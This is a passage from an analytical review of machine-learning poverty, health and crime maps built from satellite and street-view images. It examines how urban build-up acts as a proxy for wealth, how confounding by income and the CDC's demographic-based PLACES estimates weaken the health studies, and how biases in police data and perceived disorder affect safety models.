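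Part of this drop arises because wealth generally varies less among towns than across a whole country. Even a model whose errors were the same size everywhere would score lower within each group. Aiken and colleagues therefore ran a more informative test, using the same image features to predict whether a place was *urban* and then checking how well that prediction ranked places by *wealth*. The table gives their results. Its third column shows the R² that the urban label would reach without any image, calculated by squaring the correlation they report between wealth and that label.

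| Country | R² of the wealth map | R² of the urban label alone | Rank correlation of the wealth map | Rank correlation of the urban prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Peru | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Honduras | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Indonesia | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Kenya | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Nigeria | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
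| Philippines | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Mexico | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| India | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| United States | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Outside India and the United States, the urban prediction ranked wealth almost as well as the wealth map did, with a rank correlation 0.07 to 0.26 lower. In Colombia, Peru, Honduras and Indonesia, whether a place is urban explains more than four fifths as much variation as the full satellite model. For describing those countries as a whole, the images added little to the urban label, which any statistics office already has. But in Mexico, India and the United States, most of the map's accuracy must come from something other than that label.

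In Nigeria, the predicted probability that a place is urban ranked wealth better than the true label did (0.72 against 0.58). This is probably because the probability rises with how built-up a place looks, whereas the label has only two values. The proxy is better described as a scale from empty land to dense city.

The features clearly encode how built-up a place is, since they separate urban from rural places well in all ten countries. The evidence that the wealth models *use* this information is strong, but it is indirect because Aiken and colleagues did not edit any images to test it.

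### Who loses aid

Two kinds of error affect such maps, and they shift aid in opposite directions. The first is shrinkage, which pulls wealth estimates toward the average. In all ten countries the models overestimated rural wealth and underestimated urban wealth, so poor villages lose aid to towns. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) reports the same pattern for poorer and richer regions. The second error comes from relying on buildings and roads as signs of wealth. People in slums live among both, so the model overestimates their wealth and they lose aid to villages.

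To see which error has the larger effect, Aiken and colleagues simulated a programme that gives aid to the 20% of places that the map ranks as poorest. The next table compares its choices with those of a programme that uses the true survey values. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how often a programme would be right if it ignored the map and picked rural places at random.

| Country | Rural share of the true poorest fifth | Rural share of the map's choices | Correct choices from a rural lottery |
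|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 97.4% | 92.4% | 50% |
| Colombia | 88.9% | 84.7% | 59% |
| Honduras | 99.7% | 96.3% | 35% |
| Kenya | 90.9% | 87.6% | 30% |
| Nigeria | 93.1% | 90.7% | 32% |
| Mexico | 90.2% | 88.5% | 32% |
| Indonesia | 97.8% | 96.5% | 34% |
| India | 100.0% | 99.3% | 21% |
| United States | 50.0% | 52.1% | 24% |
| Philippines | 90.3% | 93.6% | 28% |

Rural places made up a smaller share of those selected using the map than of the true poorest fifth in eight countries, by 1 to 5 percentage points, and a larger share in the Philippines and the United States, by 2 to 3. Even small shifts can matter a great deal to the smaller group. In the Philippines, urban places make up 9.7% of the true poorest fifth but only 6.4% of those selected using the map, so the urban poor lose a third of their slots in the programme.

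Errors in average rank mostly follow the same pattern. The models ranked rural places too high for wealth in Colombia, India, Kenya, Mexico and Peru, and too low in Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States, with no significant difference in Honduras or Indonesia. Nigeria's rural places could rank too low for wealth on average and still lose aid because average rank covers every place in the country, while the programme depends only on the order near the bottom.

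Any inaccurate map might misdirect aid, so Aiken and colleagues also added random noise to the true wealth values until they were as inaccurate as the satellite predictions. The noisy values overrated rural wealth in most countries, usually by more than the satellite maps did. In the Philippines and the United States, though, the satellite maps shifted aid towards rural places, while noise shifted it away. The maps' reliance on how built-up a place is can explain this difference, which random error can't. A further check firmly supports this explanation only in the United States, where rural places gained more aid in those of the 100 random splits whose wealth predictions were closer to the urban predictions (a correlation of 0.47). The correlation was 0.19 in the Philippines and close to zero in the other countries.

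The simulation also provides the best evidence for the maps. Nationally, 54% to 71% of the map's choices were right. For programmes limited to the poorest fifth of urban places, 46% to 65% were right, and for rural places, 38% to 73%. A lottery would get 20% right. A fairer comparison for the national figures is a lottery among rural places, which needs no satellite. In Colombia that lottery would be right 59% of the time, so the map can add 12 points at most. In the eight countries other than Colombia and Peru, it is right no more than 35% of the time, so the map adds at least 18 points. Those eight include Honduras and Indonesia. Images that add little to a national R² can still help substantially in choosing between villages.

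### What recalibration fixed and what it needed

Mean recalibration, one of two repairs that Aiken and colleagues tried, adds one constant to every urban prediction and another to every rural one, so that each group's average matches its true average in the training data. This counteracts shrinkage and often brought the allocation closer to the correct one. But it moves aid towards rural places in every country, including those where rural places already had too much. It therefore tended to make the allocation worse in the Philippines and the United States, and in Mexico it created a rural bias that the original map didn't have.

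Threshold recalibration sets separate cut-offs for urban and rural places, so that each group gets the share of aid implied by the training data. This brought the allocation close to the correct one in all ten countries, which was inevitable because the training and test places came from the same random draw.

Neither repair changes how places rank within a group. If the map ranks a slum above a richer suburb, adding the same constant to both leaves the slum ranked higher. Recalibration can therefore correct the total aid that cities receive, but not how it is divided among their neighbourhoods.

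Both methods also need a reliable urban or rural label for every place on the map, including places no survey has covered. When the team replaced the true labels with ones predicted from the same images, threshold recalibration stopped helping, and mean recalibration made no significant difference in most countries. They suggest that the predicted labels added little information to the wealth predictions. *A high resolution urban and rural settlement map of Africa* (Kakooei, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) now provides better labels, but these also come from satellite images, so they may be wrong in the same places as a wealth map.

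### Inside cities

Later studies have mostly confirmed that wealth is harder to estimate within cities. Marty and Duhaut (2024), in *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources*, combined satellite images with Facebook advertising data and road maps in 59 countries. Their model explained 64% of the variation in wealth across all survey clusters, but 43% across urban ones. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues added mobile phone records and got rank correlations of 0.76 within rural areas and 0.52 within urban ones. Their errors were also about 11% larger in the third of divisions that differed most from their neighbours, which includes both poor enclaves in rich districts and rich enclaves in poor ones.

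In *Learning Multidimensional Urban Poverty Representation with Satellite Imagery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that signs of development can mislead inside a city, because a dense district may be an informal settlement and a bright one may be an industrial estate with few residents. They trained three networks on images sharp enough to show single buildings. One learned to estimate distances to schools, hospitals, banks and city halls, another the average floor area of buildings, and the third the brightness of lights at night. For the third, they blurred the parts of each image where the building network's attention was lowest, hoping to remove misleading lights.

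The combined model had an R² of 0.49 in Phnom Penh, 0.32 in Dhaka and 0.61 in Cape Town. A model trained only on night lights had 0.44, 0.30 and 0.59, which is 0.02 to 0.05 lower. Blurring contributed less than 0.01 in Phnom Penh, the only city where Park and colleagues tested it separately. When they applied a model trained in one city to another, the average correlation was only 0.38. They also chose to predict the number of poor people in each district, which is the poverty rate multiplied by the population, so a model could score well by recognising crowded districts, whatever their poverty rate.

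Better images and labels would help, but they are hard to get. *Deep learning with satellite images enables high-resolution income estimation* mapped income in Buenos Aires using very sharp, non-public images from Argentina's space agency and detailed income data that many countries lack.

Language models can rank images by wealth without training on survey data, but they still use the proxy. Sarmadi, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT's Multimodal Vision Capabilities to Rank Satellite Images by Poverty Level*, showed GPT-4o every pair of images from 608 survey sites in Tanzania and asked which place was wealthier. A vaguer question had given unreliable answers, so the researchers wrote the proxy into the final prompt, which told the model to look for features including infrastructure quality, the number of floors in buildings, greenery, paved roads and power lines. The ranking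 had a rank correlation of 0.56 with surveyed wealth, compared with 0.78 for a network trained on survey data. The mistakes followed from the prompt. Some poor sites ranked high because they looked green and town-like, as wealthy places there usually do, and some wealthy sites with small, tightly packed buildings and little greenery ranked low. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may well do better, but an instruction to look for paved roads would steer them to the same cue.

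### Tempov and changes over time

*A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tempov, a foundation model used to map wealth across Africa. A foundation model first learns general features from a large amount of unlabelled data, then adapts to a particular task with relatively few labels. Tempov learned from three million pairs of satellite images, each showing one settlement in two different seasons. The model was trained to give both images similar features, so that it would ignore crops and weather. The team then adapted it to predict wealth, using data from 42,993 survey clusters in 34 African countries. On test areas kept separate from the training areas, it had an R² of 0.63 across the continent.

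Tempov improves on older maps mainly by needing fewer labels. In Malawi, given an earlier census, it needed only 144 new survey points to match rival foundation models that used ten times as many. Its accuracy across Africa is not obviously higher than before. Its squared correlation was 0.68, while Yeh and colleagues reached 0.70 in 2020, though on different data and in countries their model had not trained on. Zheng and colleagues don't report separate scores for urban and rural areas. Without them, it is unclear from an R² of 0.63 how much Tempov detects beyond build-up, since the invented model that recognised only town and country scored 0.67.

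Predicting changes in wealth over time is a harder test. A village rarely becomes a town within ten years, so a model that could only distinguish the two would predict almost no change anywhere. Zheng and colleagues tested models on censuses of the same places taken a decade apart. With full census data for training, Tempov explained 69% of the variation in wealth changes in Malawi and 46% in Mozambique, while many rival models scored close to zero. When the team kept only 5% of the labels from the earlier census, Tempov's figures fell to 31% and 29%.

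Earlier attempts did much worse. Yeh and colleagues explained 15% to 17% of the variation in village-level wealth changes, and up to 50% after averaging over districts. Marty and Duhaut explained 55% of the variation in wealth levels in an average country, but only 4% of the variation in changes. Their data were noisier because the DHS visits different villages in each round, so they had to pair each village with the nearest one from an earlier survey.

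Tempov's results for Malawi and Mozambique are good evidence that a model can detect more than a fixed difference between town and country. They don't rule out that the model is detecting construction rather than wealth, because new roofs and roads are visible from space and often accompany rising wealth. A village that grew richer from remittances and spent them on school fees might look no different.

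### A coarse map or no map

Satellite wealth maps are useful because there is little other data on household wealth. Yeh and colleagues calculated that, at recent rates, an average African household would take part in a wealth or spending survey less than once in a thousand years. In most African countries, at least four years pass between national surveys. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poverty Mapping*, put the cost of an annual DHS at $1.5 million to $2 million per country. Sarmadi and colleagues also describe an abrupt shutdown of the DHS programme. This makes alternatives more valuable but threatens the supply of labels that the maps depend on.

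Old data can be less accurate than a rough estimate. Zheng and colleagues checked how well one census predicted the next, ten years later. The R² was 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique, so in Mozambique the new national average would have predicted the new figures better than the old census did. A general rise in wealth could produce a negative score even if the ranking of places hardly changed. Surveys are also imperfect. When Yeh and colleagues compared survey figures and satellite estimates with independent census data for districts in eight countries, the surveys matched the census only slightly better.

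This argument is weakest for the places that most need a map. Algama and colleagues trained a model on eight of Sri Lanka's nine provinces and used it to find the poorest quarter of divisions in the ninth. It found 94% of them when the ninth was the prosperous Western Province, but only 46% when it was the Northern Province, which has a history of war. Random selection would have found 25%, so the map was still of some use there, but much less than an official relying on the national average would have expected.

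In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) offer the most practical defence, which is to use the map only where its estimates are clear. Their model of wealth in 38 African countries has an R² of 0.75, among the best published. Yet to contain the true value 90% of the time, the range around its estimate for a typical neighbourhood must span 28.7 points on a 100-point scale. Around the average, that range runs from households with basic floors and few possessions to households with a television and a refrigerator. With the poverty line at 20 points, the model's single best estimates place 20% of the truly poor neighbourhoods above it.

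Under their method, neighbourhoods that are almost certainly above the line get nothing, those that appear clearly below it get aid directly, and survey teams visit the rest. The planner decides in advance what share of poor neighbourhoods the programme may wrongly exclude, and the method sets the cut-offs to match, using surveyed places that the model never trained on. In simulations for 17 countries, this delivered more aid to each eligible recipient than either giving to everyone or surveying everyone. The comparison with surveying everyone favours the method, because Pettersson and colleagues assumed a budget equal to the cost of a complete survey, which would leave nothing to hand out. But the method also beat giving to everyone, which has no survey costs.

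Most of the follow-up surveys went to smaller cities, the edges of towns and some rural pockets, while poorer rural areas often got aid directly and dense city centres mostly got no aid. A map that separates town from country well but ranks neighbourhoods badly would produce much the same pattern. The limit on wrongful exclusions holds only on average across all poor neighbourhoods. If the planner accepts 5%, the wrongly excluded neighbourhoods could all be slums in city centres, where the method rarely sends a surveyor. Pettersson and colleagues suggest setting separate limits for separate groups, but they have not yet tested this, and calculating a limit for slums would require survey data from enough of them.

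## Health models and the effect of income

Income affects both streets and health, so researchers who link the two usually adjust for it. They add income and other facts about residents to a regression alongside the street features, and see what the features still predict. Whether this works depends on how good the income data are and where the health figures come from. Many health figures in this field are estimates calculated from residents' age, race and education.

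### The usual study

Most studies begin with a few street features that public health researchers already suspect affect health. In *Health and the built environment in United States cities*, Keralis, Javanmardi and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to detect five features in about 31 million Street View images: crosswalks, greenery, single-lane roads, overhead utility wires and any building other than a detached house. They calculated how often each feature appeared in each census tract, a US statistical area of about 4,000 people. For each feature, they sorted 20,121 urban tracts into thirds by how often it appeared and compared rates of obesity, diabetes and other conditions between the thirds. They adjusted for age, sex, race, median income and a disadvantage score that combined poverty, unemployment, education and single parenthood.

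After adjustment, the third with the most crosswalks had 0.8 percentage points less obesity and 0.2 points less diabetes than the third with the fewest, but the middle third had 1.3 points more obesity. Each one-unit increase in the disadvantage score (normally about one standard deviation) was associated with 2.5 points more obesity and 1.7 points more diabetes.

Binge drinking was also 3.0 points higher in the tracts with the most crosswalks. Crosswalks presumably don't cause binge drinking. Young adults without children tend to live downtown, near both crosswalks and bars, and they may also be thinner. Anyone who takes the obesity result as evidence that crosswalks keep people slim needs a reason not to conclude from the drinking result that crosswalks make people drink.

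Keralis and colleagues did not publish their unadjusted results. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks to Derive Neighborhood Built Environments* (Yue, Antonietti and colleagues, 2022) includes unadjusted results for a similar analysis of 164 million images from across the country. The table gives some of the differences, in percentage points, between the third of tracts with the most of a feature and the third with the least. These differences are labeled odds ratios in the paper's headings, but odds ratios can't be negative. The adjusted figures control for population density, household size, age, income, poverty, unemployment, education and race.

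| Feature | Condition | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalks | Obesity | −4.09 | −3.07 |
| Sidewalks | High blood pressure | −5.83 | −3.12 |
| Sidewalks | Cancer | −1.82 | −0.34 |
| Single-lane roads | High blood pressure | +3.23 | +1.15 |
| Two or more cars in view | Obesity | −1.97 | −3.39 |
| Two or more cars in view | Diabetes | +0.34 | −1.23 |

Adjusting for income and demographics removed four fifths of the association between sidewalks and cancer, perhaps mostly because older people, who get more cancer, live further from city centres. It removed only a quarter of the association with obesity. Areas with more cars in view had slightly more diabetes before adjustment and clearly less after it, probably because dense districts, many of them poor, have more cars on their streets. Income and demographics can therefore hide an association as well as create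 one. Yue and colleagues entered all the adjustments together, so their results don't show how much of each change was due to income rather than age or race.

They suggest that crosswalks may be "an underutilized lever" for improving health. That goes well beyond their evidence, which only compares areas at one point in time.

### Patients instead of areas

An area with more crosswalks could have less obesity even if people living near the crosswalks are no thinner than their neighbours. Medical records partly solve this problem because they link each diagnosis to a person. Nguyen, Belnap and colleagues (2022), in *Google Street View Images as Predictors of Patient Health Outcomes, 2017–2019*, matched street features to the records of 938,085 adults in urban Utah. They adjusted for each patient's age, race, ethnicity, religion, marital status and insurance, and for the deprivation of the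 area.

The benefit of crosswalks disappeared in Utah, where patients in the tracts with the most crosswalks were 2% more likely to have diabetes and 1% more likely to be obese than patients in the tracts with the fewest. Utah patients in the greenest tracts were 10% less likely to be obese, whereas Keralis and colleagues had found 0.9 points more obesity in the greenest tracts. Patients in the tracts with the most buildings other than detached houses had 17% less diabetes and 11% less obesity, in line with the area studies. The Utah paper also reports large differences in hypertension, but these are best ignored because only 0.69% of its patients had hypertension on record.

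In the same data, for each standard deviation of extra household income in a tract, the share of images with overhead wires was 10.6 percentage points lower and the share with ample greenery was 7.5 points higher. Being uninsured was associated with 60% more diabetes, a much larger difference than for any street feature.

In *Google Street View-Derived Neighborhood Characteristics in California Associated with Coronary Heart Disease*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) studied 214,163 patients of one San Francisco health system. The odds of coronary artery disease were 26% lower in the greenest tracts than in the least green, and 18% higher in the tracts with the most dilapidated buildings than in those with the fewest. The team adjusted for the neighbourhood's socioeconomic status, but the records did not include patients' own income or education. As stand-ins, they used insurance, preferred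 language and having a regular doctor, which they concede probably missed some of the variation.

A weak stand-in can leave most of the problem in place. Suppose, as an invented example, that greenery has no effect on diabetes. Income correlates with greenery at 0.5 and with diabetes at −0.4, so greenery and diabetes correlate at 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.20. Researchers adjust for a stand-in that correlates with income at 0.6, and therefore with greenery at 0.30 and with diabetes at −0.24. The weight on greenery, in standard deviations, is then

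(−0.20 − 0.30 × −0.24) ÷ (1 − 0.30²) = −0.128 ÷ 0.91 = −0.14

Income caused the whole association, and adjusting for the stand-in removed only 30% of it.

Income effects that remain after adjustment don't obviously explain every result. In Utah, tracts with more buildings other than detached houses tended to have lower incomes, so income effects should have linked these buildings to worse health, but they were linked to better health. However, uninsured patients were less likely to live in those tracts, which makes the result harder to interpret.

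### New York: sidewalks that the software missed

In *Impact on Public Health Decision Making by Utilizing Big Data*, Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tried to work out how well it would go if New York acted on associations between street features and health. They collected 2.02 million Street View images, taken in four directions every 20 metres along the streets. Google's image-labelling software checked each image for sidewalks and crosswalks, and the team counted a feature as present when the software gave it a probability above 0.8. For each of 1,970 census tracts, they compared the share of sampled points that had each feature with rates of obesity and diabetes. Their results are relevant to measurement error and mediation, and much less to confounding.

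To assess measurement error, the study compared the sidewalks its software detected with the city's own sidewalk map. The citywide correlation between the two was only 0.214. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.39 in four of the five boroughs and was not statistically significant in Brooklyn. The software mistook the side lanes of highways, bridges and parking lots for sidewalks, and it missed real sidewalks behind vehicles, construction work and tree shade. If all the mismatch were random, any true correlation between sidewalks and obesity would shrink to about a fifth of its size. But errors from tree shade aren't random, because leafy streets are often richer, so these errors can make the sidewalk count partly reflect wealth.

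The figure of 0.214 probably understates how well the software performed. Zhang and colleagues compared the share of *points* with a sidewalk in view against the share of a tract's *area* that is sidewalk. A tract with a large park can have sidewalks on every street and still score low on area. They also had no map to check the crosswalk results against, although their main comparison of policies uses crosswalks. High accuracy scores from other studies are little reassurance. Yue and colleagues' crosswalk detector agreed with human labellers 97.2% of the time, but crosswalks appear in only 3.6% of images in the average tract, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 96% of the time.

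### New York: the mediation model

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether crosswalks and sidewalks are linked to illness through exercise. Let *X* be the share of points with the feature, *M* the share of adults who get no leisure-time exercise, and *Y* the rate of obesity or diabetes. Every equation controls for socioeconomic status, sex, age and race.

*M* = *a*₁*X* + controls + error

*Y* = *c*′*X* + *b*₁*M* + controls + error

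*Y* = *cX* + controls + error

Here *a*₁ is how much inactivity changes with the street feature, and *b*₁ is how much illness changes with inactivity when the feature stays the same. Multiplying them gives the indirect effect, the part that runs through inactivity. The direct effect, *c*′, is everything else, and with the same tracts and controls throughout, the total is the sum of the two:

*c* = *c*′ + *a*₁*b*₁

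For crosswalks and obesity, *a*₁ was −0.682 and *b*₁ was 3.60, which gives an indirect effect of −2.46. The direct effects in the table are the published total effects minus the published indirect effects.

| Feature and illness | Total effect (*c*) | Through inactivity (*a*₁*b*₁) | Direct effect (*c*′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalks, obesity | −1.11 | −2.46 | +1.35 |
| Crosswalks, diabetes | −0.15 | −1.96 | +1.81 |
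| Sidewalks, obesity | 0.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Sidewalks, diabetes | +0.02 | −0.72 | +0.75 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that inactivity largely accounts for the link between these features and illness. In the table, however, inactivity appears to account for more than the whole of each association, and a sizeable effect in the opposite direction cancels some or nearly all of inactivity's effect. If these effects were causal, crosswalks would make people thinner by getting them to exercise and fatter in some other way. That is hard to believe, and the source of the health figures, discussed below, is a more likely explanation.

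Confounding by income would be an argument against crosswalks, but mediation would not, even if taken at face value. Zhang and colleagues published only results that control for socioeconomic status, so their study does not measure how much income contributes.

### Crosswalks against exercise

The paper's best-known numbers come from a comparison of two hypothetical policies. Zhang and colleagues sorted the tracts into thirds by number of crosswalks, took 10% of the tracts in the lower two thirds, and raised their crosswalk share to the average of the top third. They then reduced physical inactivity by the same proportion and used the fitted equations to predict the effect of each change. Reducing inactivity lowered predicted obesity 4.17 times as much as adding crosswalks did (95% interval 3.84 to 4.55), and predicted diabetes 17.2 times as much (14.4 to 21.3).

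The ratios follow mostly from the coefficients. For obesity, the effect of inactivity divided by the total effect of crosswalks is 3.60 ÷ 1.11 = 3.2. For diabetes, it is 2.88 ÷ 0.153 = 19. Inactivity has a slightly smaller coefficient for diabetes than for obesity, so the ratio of 17.2 is high only because crosswalks had almost no total association with diabetes. Dividing by a number close to zero also makes the ratio unstable. The 95% interval for the crosswalk coefficient alone would allow a diabetes ratio from 12 to 46, so the published interval looks too narrow.

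The comparison also leaves out cost and feasibility. A city can paint a crosswalk, but it can't set the share of residents who exercise, and crosswalks might help raise that share. Data from a single period also can't show which way the effect runs, since obesity and diabetes may make people less active.

### Health rates made from demographics

Keralis, Yue, Zhang and their colleagues all took their health rates from one programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The programme began as 500 Cities and has been called PLACES since 2020. Its rates come from a model, like the labels of many pollution networks. Greenlund, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *PLACES*, describe how it works. The CDC starts with a large telephone survey in which people say whether a doctor has told them that they have, for example, diabetes. It then fits a regression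 for the probability *p* that a person has the condition:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = age + sex + race + education + county poverty + state effect + county effect

The state and county effects allow for places where people report more or less illness than their characteristics predict. To get a rate for a census tract, the CDC applies the equation to 208 groups of residents (13 age bands × 2 sexes × 8 racial or ethnic categories) and averages the results, weighted by each group's population in the tract. Census counts for these groups aren't broken down by education, so the CDC assigns education levels by resampling.

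This model includes poverty only as a county average, according to the CDC's current description of its method. Two tracts in the same county with the same mix of age, sex, race and education therefore get essentially the same estimated diabetes rate, even if one is much poorer or much sicker. New York City has five counties, one for each borough, so the poverty input has only five values across the 1,970 tracts that Zhang and colleagues studied.

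According to the CDC's *Using the Data*, the figures show the "statistically expected prevalence" of a condition, and the model cannot include the effects of local programmes. If new crosswalks halved obesity in one tract, the published rate for that tract would hardly change. The CDC tells communities not to evaluate local interventions with these estimates unless they have reliable local information. It also urges caution in regressions that adjust for demographics, because the estimates already incorporate demographic data. All three area studies made such adjustments.

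PLACES is still useful for its intended purpose. Greenlund and colleagues report that its estimates correlate strongly with direct surveys at state, county and city level, but say that a lack of comparable data prevents extensive validation below county level. The CDC has used county obesity estimates of this kind to decide which places could apply for its High Obesity Program.

Minnesota now has such data. Winkelman, Bergmann and colleagues (2026), in *Population Estimates and Hypertension and Diabetes Prevalence*, compared PLACES with medical records from 11 health systems that together see more than 90% of the state's residents. The survey behind PLACES reaches about five people per tract per year. In 22% of the 1,500 tracts, the two diabetes rates differed by more than a quarter. The team then tried to predict both sets of rates from the same tract characteristics, including age, race,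 education, poverty and social vulnerability:

| | PLACES | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| R² for diabetes | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| R² for hypertension | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Extra diabetes in the most vulnerable quarter of tracts (points) | 0.46 | 1.88 |
| Change in hypertension per 10 points more Black residents (points) | +0.7 | −1.0 |

Demographics predict PLACES estimates much better than they predict recorded illness, as expected, because the estimates are calculated from demographics. Part of the gap may come from errors in the records, which miss people who never see a doctor. Unequal access to care could explain the reversed result for Black residents. But the social vulnerability row suggests that PLACES understates how much more illness disadvantaged tracts have.

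### What this does to image models

A model trained to predict PLACES rates has to estimate who lives where to score well within a county. It may not need to detect income, because age, race and education are enough. It will also reproduce the CDC's underestimate of illness in the most disadvantaged places. Real differences in health enter the labels mainly through the state and county effects. National studies such as Yue and colleagues' therefore include some of these differences, but a study of one city includes almost none.

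The mediation result suffers more, because Zhang and colleagues also took physical inactivity from PLACES. An invented county with two groups of residents shows why. In group A, 20% are obese and 15% inactive, and in group B, 40% are obese and 35% inactive. If *s* is group B's share of a tract's population, the modelled rates in percent are

obesity = 20 + 20*s*

inactivity = 15 + 20*s*

so obesity equals inactivity plus 5 in every tract, whatever the residents actually do. Now suppose that *s* is 0.2 in tracts with many crosswalks and 0.6 in tracts with few. Tracts with many crosswalks will have 8 points less inactivity and 8 points less obesity. A mediation analysis without controls will find that inactivity explains the entire difference (*a*₁ = −8, *b*₁ = 1, *c*′ = 0), although nobody has measured a single person's walking in any of these tracts.

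Controlling for *s* would expose the problem in this simple case. Zhang and colleagues did control for the shares of White, Hispanic, young and old residents, but the CDC's 208 groups are much finer, and whatever the controls miss affects both inactivity and obesity. This could also produce the strange direct effects, because when inactivity is held constant, the coefficient on crosswalks can pick up differences between the CDC's formulas for two conditions. Exercise does affect weight and diabetes, but the New York figures are very weak evidence about how much of any benefit from crosswalks comes through exercise.

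### Straight from image to illness

Newer models predict illness from an image's abstract features rather than from visible objects such as crosswalks. *Learning Street View Representations with Spatiotemporal Contrast* (2025) compared networks pre-trained in different ways on street images or ordinary photographs, and they predicted obesity with an R² of 0.72 to 0.79. The comparison does not show whether any of the networks adds predictive information beyond census data.

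Hendrix, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come much closer to a proper test in *Geospatial Foundation Models Capture Health-Relevant Dimensions of Place*. They used features from six satellite foundation models to predict 40 PLACES measures in 82,646 tracts, testing only on ten states kept out of training. They also predicted the same measures from three indices of social disadvantage, each a single number per tract.

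The best of the three indices, an updated Area Deprivation Index, predicted these health figures better than every satellite model in tracts of every size. It is a single number calculated from census data, while the models used hundreds of numbers from satellite images. Its average R² was 0.45. The satellite models' average ranged from 0.31 in the smallest tracts, which are mostly urban, to 0.39 in the largest. The other two indices did worse, at 0.29 and 0.16.

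On average, the images still explained 15% of the variation that the best index left unexplained, and more for annual check-ups (36%), colorectal cancer screening (30%) and blood pressure medication (30%). For several measures, including depression and poor mental health, some of the models explained none of it. Hendrix and colleagues think the gains arise because satellite images show features of a place that matter for health and that the indices leave out.

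Demographics offer a simpler explanation. Check-ups, cancer screening and blood pressure medication all become more common with age, and PLACES estimates their rates partly from age and race, whereas a deprivation index is not designed to measure either. The satellite features predicted a tract's share of minority residents fairly well (an average R² of 0.41) but barely predicted unemployment (0.06). The images may therefore have supplied some of the demographic information that the index lacked. Hendrix and colleagues acknowledge that PLACES and the indices share socioeconomic inputs, and call for tests against directly measured health.

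A baseline that uses age and race as well as income would help to show whether images add information beyond demographics, but neither Hendrix and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues used one. PLACES estimates are poor labels for this test, because a model given the inputs the CDC used to produce them could reproduce most of the differences within a county, leaving the images little to add. Using medical records like Minnesota's as labels would make the test fair. Until someone does that, an American health department has little reason to buy an image model trained on PLACES, since it can download the PLACES estimates for free.

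## Crime, disorder and perceived safety

Researchers train safety models on three kinds of label: crimes that police recorded near each photograph, visible disorder such as litter and broken windows, or people's votes on which of two streets looks safer. These labels measure different things. A shabby estate, for example, can look frightening but have few thefts. Race and class also affect each label differently.

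### What police record

A crime enters police data only if someone reports it or an officer comes across it. In *Essays in the Economics of Crime and Policing* (2024), Zhuo and four co-authors used anonymised smartphone locations to follow nearly ten thousand police officers through 21 of the largest US cities. Officers spent 0.36% more time in a neighbourhood for each extra percentage point of Black residents. The disparity persisted after the team controlled for population density, socioeconomic conditions and crime, and it predicted a large share of the racial disparities in stops and arrests.

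At that rate, a neighbourhood that is 80% Black gets about a quarter more police time than one that is 10% Black. If both have the same number of drug deals, and officers detect deals in proportion to the hours they spend there, the first will have about a quarter more recorded drug offences. A network that can recognise such neighbourhoods from their housing will score better by predicting this difference.

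Robbery, burglary and car theft are usually reported to the police by victims, so patrols affect those figures less. But victims don't report every crime, and Abraham, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Crime and Visually Perceived Safety of the Built Environment* that vandalism in particular may go unreported in low-income areas where people have little trust in the police. Recorded crime in a poor district can therefore be too high for one offence and too low for another, and a model trained on the total will learn a mixture of the two errors.

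### Disorder that cameras count and disorder that people see

Visible disorder seems easier to measure, because a camera can record it directly. Stanford HAI's *Detecting Signs of Urban Decay* (2022) describes an index by Andrea Vallebueno and Yong Suk Lee, who trained an object detector to find eight things in street images: potholes, graffiti, garbage, tents, barred or broken windows, discoloured or dilapidated façades, weeds and utility markings. They labelled only material objects, and they kept faces, bodies and foreign-language signs out of the model's predictions so that the race or ethnicity of people in the images would not affect its detection of decay.

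That removes the most direct way for race to affect the index, but many of the listed features still depend on money. A discoloured façade may mean that the owner can't afford paint, and tents are a sign of homelessness. Utility markings, which crews spray on the road before digging, may mean that the street is about to be repaired. Vallebueno and Lee want cities to use the index alongside existing data, not as the sole basis for allocating resources.

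Asking residents about disorder gives a different label, one in which race matters a great deal. The main evidence comes from Chicago, where Sampson and Raudenbush (2004), in *Seeing Disorder*, compared what people said about their neighbourhoods with what cameras recorded there. Their 2005 summary, *Neighborhood stigma and the perception of disorder*, describes the method. In 1995, interviewers asked 3,585 adults in 478 block groups (areas of about 1,300 people) whether problems such as litter, graffiti, public drinking and drug dealing were a big problem, somewhat of a problem or not a problem. Over the same period, a vehicle with two video recorders drove slowly down every street in the sample, and trained observers coded the disorder they saw.

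Sampson and Raudenbush found that residents perceived more disorder where there was more poverty and where more of their neighbours were Black or Latino. Observed disorder explained 73% of the variation between neighbourhoods in perceived disorder. But when they added poverty and racial composition to the regression, the link with observed physical disorder disappeared, and the link with observed social disorder, such as drinking in the street, fell by half.

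Residents of every group, including Black residents, perceived more disorder as the Black share of a neighbourhood's population rose. However, Black residents reported less disorder than White residents of the same block group. Sampson and Raudenbush conclude that people use stereotypes about places to fill in what they can't see, and can hold these stereotypes without personal hostility to the residents.

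The cameras may have missed some disorder, because they filmed only between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. and a good deal of drinking and drug dealing happens at night. If they measured disorder with error, the regression would shift some weight to race and poverty even if every resident answered accurately, just as weight shifted to wealth in the invented traffic example. However, random error of this kind would normally weaken the link with physical disorder without removing it.

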